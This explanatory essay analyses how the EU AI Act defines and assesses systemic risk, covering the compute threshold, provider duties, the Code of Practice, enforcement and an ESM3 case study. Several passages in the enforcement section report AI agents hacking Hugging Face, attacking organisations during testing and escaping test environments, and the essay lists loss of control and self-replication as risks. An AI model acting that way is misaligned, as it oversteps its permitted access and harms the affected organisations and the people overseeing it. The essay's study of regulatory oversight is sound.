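# Systemic risk in the EU AI Act as a measure of severity

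## Who must assess systemic risk, and under which rules

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its rules take effect in stages until August 2028. Most of the Act covers AI systems for particular uses, such as recruitment or medical devices. Chapter V covers general-purpose AI models, which can competently do a wide range of tasks and can be built into other companies' products. The European Parliament Research Service's *AI Act* (2025) gives OpenAI's GPT models, Google's Gemini and Mistral's models as examples. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider, wherever the company is based. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties, including assessing and mitigating "systemic risk".

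Article 3(2) of the Act, reproduced as *EU AI Act* in AGORA's online archive of AI laws, defines risk as the combination of the probability that a harm occurs and the severity of that harm. The article gives no formula for combining them, so an assessor may multiply the two, plot them on a grid or argue in prose, but must consider both. The assessor therefore has to judge how bad the harm would be, whether it is a likely nuisance or a very unlikely catastrophe.

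Systemic risk is the risk that the most advanced AI models, or others with an equivalent impact, cause large-scale harm. The European Commission, the EU's executive, uses nearly the same words in its published answers on the subject. The full definition, in Article 3(65), adds conditions about a model's reach, the kinds of harm, and how the harm spreads from company to company and user to user.

### How a model comes under the regime

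Article 51, reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 51*, provides two routes. Under the first, a model is covered if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced general-purpose models. This test is easier to apply because the law presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic), a limit called the compute threshold.

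Under the second route, the Commission may designate a model whose capabilities or impact are equivalent to those covered by the first. It may do so on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a body of 60 independent experts. Annex XIII lists the criteria, which include availability to at least 10,000 registered business users in the Union.

Much of the detail on how these rules apply comes from the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*, dated 18 July 2025. The guidelines do not bind providers, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission has said that it will base its enforcement on them. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose when its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The threshold for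 systemic risk is a hundred times higher, at 10^25 FLOP.

Under the guidelines, the standard for "high-impact capabilities" rises as the best models improve, so a model that counted among the most advanced in one year may not do so a few years later. The Commission can also change the compute threshold through a delegated act, a type of secondary legislation.

A provider whose model meets the threshold must notify the Commission without delay and within two weeks. Developers plan and reserve computing power in advance, so the Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main pre-training run, which gives the model its general abilities. If the estimate exceeds 10^25, the two weeks begin then, before training. If it doesn't, the provider must keep tracking how much computing power it actually uses. In the notification, the provider gives the estimate to two significant figures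 and explains how it was reached.

Along with its notification, a provider may argue that its model, exceptionally, poses no systemic risk. The provider bears the burden of proof and usually argues that the model is not among the most advanced. It can support this claim with actual or forecast benchmark results and details of the model's architecture, training data and expected tool use. A provider can also accept that the model has high-impact capabilities but deny that it poses systemic risk. That is much harder to argue, because the Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for exclusion. It considers that a model still poses a risk even if safeguards contain it. The Act also sets no level of harm below which a risk stops being systemic, so a provider cannot rely on showing that the worst outcome would fall below a threshold.

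A provider that contests its model's classification must still meet its duties while the Commission decides. If the Commission rejects the challenge, the duties apply from the date the model met the condition in Article 51. If the Commission accepts it, the duties end on the day the provider learns of the decision, but the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially. A provider whose model the Commission has designated under Annex XIII can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. The law firm Taylor Wessing notes that the Commission must also publish and update a list of models with systemic risk.

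Companies that adapt someone else's model rarely fall under these rules. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a company that fine-tunes a model becomes a provider only when the modification uses more than a third of the original model's training compute.

### Numbers for coverage, none for harm

All the figures so far describe the model, the number of its business users or a deadline. The legislators used numbers to decide which models are covered, but they set no number of deaths or sum of money to define how severe a harm must be. Other rules do set such a threshold for catastrophic or severe harm, and readers who know those rules tend to look for an equivalent in the Act. The only candidate is the compute threshold, which helps decide which models are covered.

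A provider that trains a model with 2 × 10^25 FLOP must assess systemic risk, because the law presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities. But the compute figure does not show whether the model could help to cause ten deaths or ten thousand, or whether either would be enough for the risk to count as systemic. Doubling the compute does not double the severity either. The Commission itself calls training compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and capability is only one of the factors that determine how much harm follows. Citing the compute figure as evidence of severity therefore confuses the condition that triggers the assessment with its result.

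A compute threshold is practical because a provider can estimate compute before it has a model to test, while a casualty estimate at that stage would be guesswork. The drawback is that the assessor has to make the severity judgement that the law leaves open.

### What covered providers must do

Article 55(1) sets out four duties, which *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces in full. They come on top of the documentation and copyright duties that apply to general-purpose models more widely. A provider must:

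- evaluate the model with standardised, state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave, and document that testing;
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level, including their sources, whether these lie in the model's development, its release or its use;
- track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the Commission body that supervises these models, without undue delay;
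- keep the model and its physical infrastructure adequately secure against cyberattack.

A provider has to grade severity under the second duty, and much of the evidence comes from the tests under the first. Both duties are continuous. Under the guidelines, a model's lifecycle starts with the large pre-training run and includes the provider's later development of the model, before and after release. A provider therefore cannot assess a model only once, at launch, and can breach Article 55 by assessing badly even if no harm has occurred.

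The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but for models that were on the market before that date, providers have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

### What signing the Code proves

Article 55 is short, and the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice supplies the detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission published it on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the Act's deadline of 2 May. If no adequate code had been ready by 2 August 2025, the Commission could have written common rules instead, under a provision reproduced in Holistic AI's *Article 56*. Only one of the Code's three chapters, Safety and Security, concerns systemic risk, and "the Code" here means that chapter.

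The safety and security chapter of the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI has ten commitments. Signatories agree to write a safety and security framework; to identify a model's systemic risks, analyse them and decide whether they are acceptable; to put both safety and security measures in place; to send the AI Office a report on the model; to assign responsibility for the risks within the company; to report serious incidents; and to keep records. Signing is voluntary. The signatories include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), an Arabic news report that draws on the Commission's list.

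A signatory that keeps its commitments under the Code does not thereby conclusively prove that it complies with the Act. The Code's introductory text states this, and Article 55(2) supports it. Under that article, a provider may rely on a code of practice "to demonstrate compliance" until a harmonised standard exists, meaning a technical standard that a European standards body adopts at the Commission's request. Only providers that meet a harmonised standard receive a "presumption of conformity", and only as far as the standard covers the duty in question. Some commentary wrongly extends this presumption to signatories of the Code. Providers that follow neither a code nor a standard must show the Commission another adequate means of compliance.

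Under Article 56(6), as given on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the AI Office and the European AI Board, which brings together the member states, assess whether a code of practice covers the duties. The Commission may then approve the code and give it "general validity within the Union". Neither step creates a presumption of conformity. According to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*, the Commission and the member states have confirmed that the Code is an adequate voluntary tool for demonstrating compliance.

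With a presumption, the Commission would have to show that a provider had fallen short. Without one, a signatory offers its adherence as evidence and the Commission weighs it. No provider currently has the presumption for its Article 55 duties, because the Commission had not yet requested standards for general-purpose models by October 2026, according to the European Parliament Research Service. Signatories did get some leniency at first, as the AI Office undertook that until August 2026 it would treat those that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

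### Enforcement since August 2026

That period ended on 2 August 2026, when the Commission gained the power to enforce Chapter V. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026), it can demand information and documents, obtain access to a model to evaluate it, order a provider to reduce risks, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. It can also fine a provider for a false, incomplete or misleading answer to a request for information, and it will normally hold a structured dialogue with the provider before ordering any measure (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). The strongest measure is to take a model off the EU market. Asked in September about incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a Commission spokesman said that "in extreme cases" it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models".

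The rules have barely changed. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk AI systems, which are a separate category. The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) still dates the Chapter V duties from August 2025 and the power to fine from August 2026. Article 51 has not changed since adoption, so the compute threshold remains 10^25, although the Commission's website described it as "currently under review" in the spring of 2026.

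The first formal requests for information went out in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August and reports that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on Article 55. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August and describes two sets of requests. One asked about safety, security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. News reports often attach the figure of 30 to the safety questions, but it seems to refer to this second set, which concerned copyright.

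In July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had attacked three organisations during testing. It is disputed whether the Act covers such cases. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model is on the market, and some lawyers conclude that the law does not cover a model still in testing. A Commission official said in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* that the rules do not apply during testing but do apply once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market.

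That answer can be challenged, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) depends on whether the provider has released the model and does not mention effects. The Commission might do better to rely on its own guidelines. Under these, if the escaped agents ran on a later version of a model already on sale, both versions belong to one lifecycle, and the duty to assess covers all of it. Under the FAQ, some internal use also counts as placing a model on the market, for instance use in a process that is essential to a service for third parties. No court has ruled on either reading.

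In the autumn the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the incidents. Commissioner Henna Virkkunen said in Lisbon that it had sent further, more specific questions on 6 November, because the reports it had received did not give it an overall picture and it had learned of some cases from the press (ECO, *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA*, 2026). According to Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026), the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have since changed their risk assessment and their safety and security practices.

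Critics doubt that questions will be enough. In an open letter that Uuk describes, three civil society groups and researchers such as Stuart Russell point out that the most demanding duties depend on what providers declare about themselves, and ask the EU to build the capacity to check those declarations. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report in which Pour Demain, one of the three groups, found the AI Office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for this work by 2030.

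The Commission had not formally opened an investigation by October, although press reports, including Constantin (2026), *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, already referred to one. In early December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open proceedings against both companies that month or in January. The Commission's spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

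## Reading the legal definition clause by clause

If the Commission accuses a provider of assessing a systemic risk badly, the provider can reply that the risk was not systemic. Whether the reply works depends on Article 3(65), a single sentence in AGORA's copy of the Act. It defines a systemic risk as one that is "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose AI models and can spread "at scale across the value chain". The risk must also have "a significant impact on the Union market", either because of the models' reach or because of actual or foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights, public security or society at large. Lawyers disagree about several of these phrases, and an assessor's reading can determine whether discrimination, false answers or the risks from a specialised biology model count as systemic.

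### What "systemic" meant in finance

The term "systemic risk" comes from banking. In the 1930s, the failure of local banks brought down others across the financial system, and economists later used the term for that danger. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards (2025) trace its use in regulation from a 1990 report on payments between banks to the European Systemic Risk Board, which the EU set up after the 2008 financial crisis. The Board's founding regulation defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could have "serious negative consequences for the internal market and the real economy". The financial system means all financial institutions, markets, products and market infrastructures, according to the text in Better Regulation's *Article 2 Definitions*.

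The economist George Kaufman and the law professor Kenneth Scott described systemic risk in 2003 as the risk of "breakdowns in an entire system", as opposed to its parts. They took correlated movements among most or all of the parts as evidence of it. On this view, a bank can lose billions without a systemic failure if other banks carry on as before, while a smaller loss can be systemic if it spreads between banks through loans and payments.

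The AI Act keeps the financial definition's requirement that consequences appear in the internal market, and its idea of spread along a chain, but Article 3(65) does not name a system that has to break down or mention correlated failure. Someone judging a financial risk can ask whether payments would still clear and banks would still lend. An assessor under the Act has no equivalent question, because a model can do significant harm to health or rights while every institution goes on working. Neither definition specifies a sum of money, but a disruption of the financial system is at least a recognisable event.

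Carey (2025), in *Regulating Uncertainty*, thinks the concept of systemic risk has become too wide in moving from finance to the AI Act. In finance, he argues, systemic risk arises within a network of institutions and is well documented from past crises. The risks of AI models also come from their contact with society, and he calls them speculative and diffuse. Hacker and colleagues think the concept has become too narrow, because it ties risk to the capabilities of advanced models, whereas research on finance studied how the parts of a system interact. Several ordinary models that fail in the same way at once could pose a systemic risk in the financial sense without fitting Article 3(65). Hacker and colleagues would judge a risk by four other criteria: the scale of the expected damage, collective harm that exceeds the sum of individual harms, irreversibility, and the complexity that lets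 failures cascade.

The financial meaning of systemic risk and the AI Act's meaning may coincide in one field. The European Systemic Risk Board's warning on *systemic cyber risks stemming from frontier artificial intelligence models* (2026) shows that financial supervisors now see the most advanced AI models as a source of systemic risk in their own sense. It is unsettled how far judges will let the financial meaning guide newer laws. One author at EU Law Analysis (2026) reads the General Court's judgment in *Amazon v Commission*, a case on platform law, as rejecting one use of the financial analogy but not its other uses.

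### "Specific to the high-impact capabilities"

Article 3(64) defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with those of the most advanced general-purpose models. Carey calls this recursive, since advanced models can be measured only against other advanced models. The provider also has to assess a model's risks before release, even though, according to Recital 111, the full range of its capabilities may become clearer only afterwards.

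The harder word is "specific". Hacker and colleagues distinguish three ways to read it, which may be called the category, level and shared-capability readings:

- On the category reading, only the most advanced ("frontier") models pose this kind of risk at all.
- On the level reading, weaker models may pose the same kind of risk, but the combination of probability and severity is markedly higher in frontier models.
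- On the shared-capability reading, the risk only has to come from something frontier models can do, such as writing text, even if weaker models can do it too.

The table shows whether three risks would meet this one condition under each reading.

| Risk | Category reading | Level reading | Shared-capability reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help with biological weapons | No: older models can give some help | Yes, if frontier models give attackers much more help | Yes |
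| Large-scale discrimination | No: older models show bias too | Arguable: the evidence on bias is mixed | Yes |
| False answers | No: older models invent facts too | Doubtful: error rates fall as models improve | Yes |

Biological weapons are the easiest case for the level reading, because the assessor can compare what a would-be attacker achieves with a frontier model and with an older one. Discrimination is less clear. Hacker and colleagues cite work by Anthropic in which larger models, trained with human or AI feedback, showed less of certain explicit biases, and other research in which implicit bias grew with model size in Meta's Llama and OpenAI's GPT families. They still conclude that discrimination qualifies, mainly because people use advanced models for more purposes and trust them more. This step is weak because wide use is a matter of reach, which Article 3(65) treats separately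 from capabilities. The argument works only if people use the model widely because of what it can do.

The risk from false answers may well be lower with a better model. Chelli and colleagues (2024), whom the paper cites, found an error rate of 40 percent for GPT-3.5 and 29 percent for GPT-4, though both models are now several generations old. Hacker and colleagues see only "a narrow road" to counting the risk as systemic, which is that an advanced model may state falsehoods more convincingly and attach plausible sources, so that more people act on them. An assessor who makes this argument needs evidence of what users do with false answers, which a benchmark error rate does not provide.

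The three scholars would prefer the shared-capability reading but settle on the level reading. They reject the shared-capability reading because the Code describes the relevant capabilities narrowly, with examples such as cyber offence, and because the Commission's guidelines treat high-impact capabilities as distinguishing the most advanced models. Article 51 also ties these capabilities to benchmarks and training compute, which would make little sense if ordinary text generation were enough. The category reading would exclude many risks the legislators had in mind. The level reading fits the definition of risk in Article 3(2), since probability and severity both come in degrees, and *Recital 110*, on the European Commission's website, under which systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities.

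The Code and the guidelines do not bind a court, so the strongest support for the level reading comes from the Act itself. Recital 110 supports that reading, but it also lists the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content" among the systemic risks and counts a model's reliability and fairness among the factors that influence them. Recitals do not bind a court either, but they help it interpret the articles, and a judge who relied on recital 110 for the level reading would find it hard to dismiss false answers altogether.

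If the level reading is right, a risk that is about as high in older models as in the newest ones is not systemic, however severe it is. The assessor therefore needs to estimate the risk for both the model and a baseline, and the result depends on the baseline. If each generation of models gives an attacker slightly more help than the last, no model adds much compared with its predecessor, but all the recent ones do compared with the models of three years earlier. Using models that were clearly never at the frontier as the baseline avoids this problem. A casualty threshold doesn't require such a comparison, as it only concerns how bad the outcome would be.

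Hacker and colleagues think the law is wrong to tie systemic risk to the most advanced models. As those models improve, another model can lose its systemic-risk status even though its use and risks have not changed. They add that less advanced models also do serious harm, such as image generators well behind the frontier that people use to make fake nude pictures. They accept that legislators may want to burden only the largest developers, to spare small firms or to draw a clear line. But they want the Act to state openly that this is a choice about who has duties, and to define systemic risk separately.

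### "A significant impact on the Union market"

The word "market" can be read economically, so that a risk counts only if it disturbs trade, production or employment. The Act's origins support this reading. The EU adopted the Act largely under Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, which allows the EU to harmonise national rules for the internal market, and much of the Act's structure comes from product safety law. On this reading, an assessor could count an attack on people's dignity or on an election only for its commercial consequences.

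Hacker and colleagues prefer a reading that includes rights. They point out that Article 3(65) mentions negative effects on fundamental rights as a cause of the market impact, and that Article 1(1) lists the protection of health, safety, fundamental rights, democracy, the rule of law and the environment among the Act's aims. Drawing on the economic historian Karl Polanyi, they argue that law creates and shapes markets. In their view, fundamental rights are part of the legal order that creates the Union market, so violating them on a large scale affects that market even if nobody loses money.

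The wording does not settle which reading is correct, since the definition still requires a market impact on top of the effect on rights. But under the economic reading, a law that aims to protect health and rights for their own sake would, oddly, count damage to them only to the extent that it harmed businesses. The reading that includes rights is therefore better, although a provider could defend the economic one in court.

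For many risks, it makes no practical difference whether market impact is read as purely economic. An epidemic would close businesses as well as kill people. Hacker and colleagues show that discrimination also has economic effects, because biased hiring tools keep employers from finding the best candidates and biased credit scoring cuts protected groups off from capital. The reading matters most for harms whose economic costs are diffuse, such as false claims about individuals or the gradual corruption of political debate. For these, an assessor can describe the effect on rights first and add whatever economic evidence exists. Hacker and colleagues would like the Commission to confirm in guidelines that market impact is not purely economic, and would eventually delete the market impact condition from Article 3(65).

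### "Due to their reach, or due to" negative effects

The "or" in the definition seems to make reach sufficient on its own. Recital 111 supports this reading, since it treats a model as presenting systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities "or significant impact on the internal market due to its reach". Hacker and colleagues, however, do not list reach as a separate element of the definition. They require a risk to be significant for rights, health, safety or society, and they include reach only through the risk's spread along the value chain.

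Reach alone cannot make a risk systemic, because Article 3(65) defines a type of risk, and under Article 3(2) there is no risk without possible harm. A model that half of Europe used with no possibility of harm would have an enormous impact on the market but pose no systemic risk. But ignoring reach would leave the words "due to their reach" without effect. The reading that gives every word an effect is that reach removes the need to show one of the listed negative effects, but some possible harm is still required.

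Suppose thousands of small firms use the same model through their bookkeeping software, and it makes the same error in all their accounts. Nobody falls ill, and it would be a stretch to call this harm to public security or to society as a whole, but the firms lose money, and the loss is large because so many of them depend on one model. The case would fall within the definition because of the model's reach, provided the risk was also specific to its advanced capabilities. This case also comes closest to the financial idea of a shared exposure.

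Recital 111 seems to allow reach to substitute for high-impact capabilities. But Article 3(65) always requires the link to those capabilities, and a recital cannot remove a condition that an article imposes. The recital and the article are easier to reconcile if the recital concerns which models are covered, since the Commission can designate a model whose impact is equivalent to that of the most capable models.

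Because of the "or", a model with few users can also pose a systemic risk if one of them could use it to cause an epidemic, so a provider cannot dismiss a risk merely because it has few customers.

### "Propagated at scale across the value chain"

Article 3 defines 68 terms, but not "value chain". Hacker and colleagues read propagation across the value chain as vertical spread, from a model into the services and applications that other companies build on it. For example, a flaw in a model could spread to a bank's chatbot or a recruiter's screening tool and affect the people who deal with either. On their reading, horizontal spread from one user to another, as when a false story circulates on social media, would not be enough on its own to meet the definition.

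The definition is less clear about what has to spread. It makes more sense to read it as requiring that the capacity to cause harm can pass down the value chain, from the provider to a company that builds on the model and then to a user who misuses it. The harm itself can then occur anywhere. If the harm had to travel down the chain, the definition would exclude biological weapons, because a virus spreads by infection rather than from provider to user. That reading cannot be right, since Recital 110 names such weapons as a concern. Carey makes a similar distinction when he argues that models create the potential for systemic risk and that the systems built on them make it real.

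The phrase "can be" requires only that spread is possible, even if it has not happened. This is relevant to the July incidents, in which agents broke into other organisations during testing. No company building on the models passed the harm along, but if models on sale have the same hacking abilities, those abilities can spread to every product that uses them.

The definition's grammar also leaves unclear whether every systemic risk must be able to spread. Hacker and colleagues quote the definition with an "and" before "that can be propagated", which makes the capacity to spread a separate condition. AGORA's text has no "and", so the phrase could instead describe only the negative effects just before it, and a risk that qualified through reach would not have to meet the condition. The difference is small in practice, since a model with wide reach will usually have a long value chain. The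 Code requires the capacity to spread in every case, and doing the same is the safer course for assessors for now.

Carey sees a gap in the Act. The model's provider must assess systemic risk, but a company that builds a product on the model has no matching duty unless its product falls into one of the Act's high-risk categories. The company that knows most about how the product affects people may therefore have no obligation to look for systemic risk. Carey acknowledges that extending the duty to such companies would burden small firms and spread responsibility across many companies.

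### What the definition leaves out, and recital 110

Article 3(65) sets no minimum death toll, financial loss or probability, and no period within which the harm must occur. The harm also doesn't have to come from a single event, so millions of small wrongs over several years can add up to a systemic risk. The legislators could have set a numerical limit, as they did in Article 3(61), which defines a "widespread infringement" partly by the number of member states concerned, two or three depending on the case. For systemic risk, they used "significant" and "at scale" without defining either term.

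The nearest thing to a magnitude is in recital 110. Its general examples are major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors, serious consequences for public health and safety, and negative effects on democratic processes and on public and economic security, as well as the harmful content already mentioned. It then lists concerns that "international approaches" have identified. These include:

- deliberate misuse, and loss of control over models that do not follow human intentions;
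- lower barriers to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;
- offensive cyber capabilities;
- models that control physical systems or interfere with critical infrastructure;
- models that copy themselves or train other models;
- bias and discrimination, disinformation and harm to privacy.

The last item in the recital is the risk that one event sets off a chain reaction with "considerable negative effects" that could affect "up to an entire city ...". A "domain activity" is presumably a field of activity, such as hospital care or payments. This passage comes closest to the financial meaning of "systemic risk", since harm spreads from one part of a system to the next.

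"Up to" marks the top of a range, so an entire city is not a minimum, and the chain reaction is one example among many. The same recital mentions discrimination "with risks to individuals, communities or societies", with no chain reaction. The scale is also too loose to serve as a measure, because European cities range from a few thousand inhabitants to several million, and a "community" could be a village or a minority spread across the continent. The passage does show that a risk can be systemic without threatening a whole country. A provider therefore has a weak case for excluding a scenario because it would affect "only" one city.

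### A protein model that does not fit

Under the legal definition, the size of a possible harm decides little by itself, as ESM3 shows. ESM3 is a family of models that the company EvolutionaryScale trained on proteins, the molecules that carry out most functions in living cells. A user supplies part of a protein's sequence, three-dimensional structure or function, and the model fills in the rest, so scientists can design proteins that do not exist in nature. Anyone can download the smallest version for research, but the company offers the larger ones only through an online service with safety filters.

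Qureshi, Griffith and colleagues (2026), in *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk*, divided a biological attack into seven steps, from forming the intention to releasing the agent, and judged that ESM3 could make four of them easier: design, building, learning from tests, and weaponisation. They describe these ratings as subjective and did not test them in experiments. Peppin and colleagues (2025), whom they cite, think that current biological tools are unlikely to add much to the real danger, so the probability of this grave harm is in dispute.

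If Qureshi and colleagues are right about the danger, ESM3 meets most of the definition. An engineered pathogen would have a foreseeable effect on public health and disrupt the Union market on either reading. A protein model has far fewer users than a chatbot, but it can meet the definition through negative effects instead of reach. Other software can use its predictions, and people can copy the open version freely, so the capacity for harm can spread. ESM3 also plausibly helps a protein designer more than weaker models do, as the level reading requires, though nobody has measured this for an attacker.

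ESM3 does not satisfy the words "of general-purpose AI models". Under Article 3(63), a general-purpose AI model must display "significant generality" and perform a wide range of distinct tasks, but the Act does not specify whether many tasks within biology are enough. Recital 98 supports including ESM3, because it treats models with at least a billion parameters, trained on a large amount of data, as sufficiently general, and the smallest version of ESM3 has 1.4 billion. The Commission's guidelines support excluding it, because ESM3 processes and generates proteins, not human language, and so fails their working test for generality. The guidelines also give a model built for physical systems as an example of one outside the rules.

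The compute threshold doesn't cover the model either, because its training used less than 10^25 FLOP. The Commission can designate only general-purpose models, so it would have to adopt a broader view of generality before it could designate this one. Annex XIII does list biological sequences among the types of input and output to consider. Qureshi and colleagues recommend that the Commission adopt the broader view and that the guidelines be rewritten to match. Their more thorough alternative is to amend the Act so that it can cover a model for its risks even if the model is not general-purpose.

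The Act starts with the type of model rather than the harm it might cause, such as an epidemic. An assessor at a company like EvolutionaryScale could therefore conclude, correctly under the current guidelines, that the law requires no assessment of systemic risk, even if the company's model is dangerous.

### Is the definition too vague to apply?

Carey's main criticism is that the Act turns scientific uncertainty about AI into legal uncertainty. He calls the thresholds "empty" formulas, a phrase from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann, because they look like decisions but leave the real decision for later. Companies then fill the gap through their own risk assessments and by helping to draft the Code. He expects them to favour risks that engineers can measure and to neglect the rest. The final Code partly supports his prediction, since discrimination is not among the four risks that every signatory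 must assess.

In a paper summarised in Chair AI Regulation's *Fitting “Systemic Risks” into a Taxonomy in the EU CoP*, Theodoros Karathanasis makes a related criticism of the wording. "High-impact" describes the source of the risk and "significant impact" describes its result, but the repeated word "impact" makes the two easy to confuse. A provider could exploit this by conceding that a risk is significant but denying that it is systemic. The level reading makes that defence even easier, because the provider can add that older models are just as dangerous.

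One of Carey's examples weakens his case, at least as an argument for precise numbers. The EU once regulated the mesh of fishing nets so that small fish could escape, and scientists later doubted that catching only the larger fish was good for the stock. He uses the episode to show that law depends on science that may change, but it also shows that the science behind an exact figure can come into doubt. A death toll in Article 3(65) would not have depended on biology in the same way, but someone would still have had to estimate how many deaths each new model might cause, and the uncertainty lies in that estimate. Carey accepts that detailed rules can become rigid and that loose ones can leave companies unsure what the law requires.

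The argument for a broad reading is that EU courts consider a provision's purpose and context as well as its words, and the Act's purpose includes a "high level of protection" for health, safety and fundamental rights. The definition also covers "reasonably foreseeable" effects, so a provider cannot wait for harm to occur. This fits the precautionary principle in EU law, which allows authorities to act against a serious risk before the science is settled.

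Precaution is a stronger reason to examine a risk than to punish a company for missing it. Examining one more scenario takes a large developer some tests and staff time, whereas a fine can reach 3 percent of worldwide turnover. A company could fairly object if the Commission imposed such a fine based on a reading that neither the Act nor the guidelines had made clear. It is therefore reasonable to read the definition broadly when choosing what to assess and more strictly when deciding whether a provider broke the law.

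Some of the ambiguity will remain until the Court of Justice rules on it. In the Institute for Law & AI's *Announcing the Cambridge Commentary on EU General-Purpose AI Law* (2026), the commentary's general editor, Christoph Winter, says that many of the most important provisions "admit of more than one reasonable interpretation". The commentary sets out the strongest arguments for each interpretation, although it began with Chapter V, not the definitions in Article 3. Assessors who exclude discrimination because they follow the level reading can record that choice, the baseline they used, and whether the shared-capability reading would have changed the result. The AI Office can then dispute the interpretation without having to guess what it was.

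## Deciding which risks count as systemic

Article 3(65) defines systemic risk, but a provider still has to work out which systemic risks its own model poses. Signatories of the Code do this by following the procedure in Commitment 2 of the final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025).

Signatories write scenarios, test the model, bring in outside evaluators and decide what is acceptable only for the risks they have identified. If a provider leaves a risk off its list, the Code does not oblige anyone to grade its severity.

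### The fixed list and the open search

Measure 2.1 gives a risk two ways onto the list. Four "specified systemic risks" are always on it:

- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear:** the model enables attacks or accidents, for example by making weapons much easier for malicious people to obtain or much more harmful.
- **Loss of control:** people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
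- **Cyber offence:** the model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure.
- **Harmful manipulation:** the model enables someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or of people who take high-stakes decisions.

A provider does not have to decide whether these four risks are specific to its model's capabilities, because the drafters answered that question for every covered model. After testing, it may still conclude that its own model adds very little to one of them. The descriptions contain no figures, and the Code does not define terms such as "large-scale" and "significantly", so the assessor has to judge scale here too.

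For all other risks, the provider runs an open search in three steps. It first lists risks that could stem from the model and be systemic. The Code groups these into five types, which match the effects named in Article 3(65): risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The provider must consider general evidence, such as research and incident databases, and what it knows about its own and similar models, including near misses. It must also consider relevant information from the AI Office, the scientific panel and bodies the AI Office has endorsed for this purpose.

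The Code adds examples that signatories "will draw upon" at this step, including major accidents, harm to critical infrastructure or public mental health, discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to the environment or to democratic processes, concentration of power, and illegal or hateful content such as child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. A risk belongs on the list if it "could" be systemic, so an assessor who removes one at this point because it is probably not systemic has skipped the analysis.

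The next step is to examine each risk's nature and its sources. The sources are the model's capabilities, its propensities (how it tends to behave), and the setting in which people use it. For example, if the risk is that a model gives dangerous medical advice, the relevant capability is writing fluent medical prose, the propensity is inventing facts, and the setting includes the number of users and whether a doctor checks the answers. Separating these sources shows the assessor which evidence to collect, since a capability test alone would miss most of this risk.

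Finally, the provider decides which of the risks are systemic. Under the Code's precautionary principle, it should extrapolate from current adoption rates and development trends, so it cannot dismiss a risk just because the model has few users today.

### Nine characteristics and no weights

Appendix 1.2 divides the nature of a risk into three "essential" characteristics, taken from Article 3(65), and six "contributing" ones. The examples in the table do not come from the Code.

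| Characteristic | Status | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Specific to high-impact capabilities | Essential | Only the most advanced models can plan and carry out a long network intrusion |
| Significant impact on the Union market | Essential | An attack closes ports in several member states |
| Impact can spread at scale across the value chain | Essential | A flaw in one model appears in every customer-service product built on it |
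| Depends on capability | Contributing | A model finds more software vulnerabilities as its coding improves |
| Depends on reach | Contributing | A biased model rejects more job applicants as more employers use it |
| High velocity | Contributing | Malicious code infects thousands of machines before anyone can issue a fix |
| Compounding or cascading | Contributing | A failure at a payment company stops shops, then their suppliers |
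| Difficult or impossible to reverse | Contributing | Someone releases an engineered virus |
| Asymmetric impact | Contributing | One person with a model's help harms thousands |

The Code has no rule for weighing these characteristics. The word "essential" suggests that a risk must have all three characteristics in that group. The Code does not specify how many of the six contributing characteristics a risk needs, whether some count for more than others, or whether strong ones can make up for doubt about an essential one.

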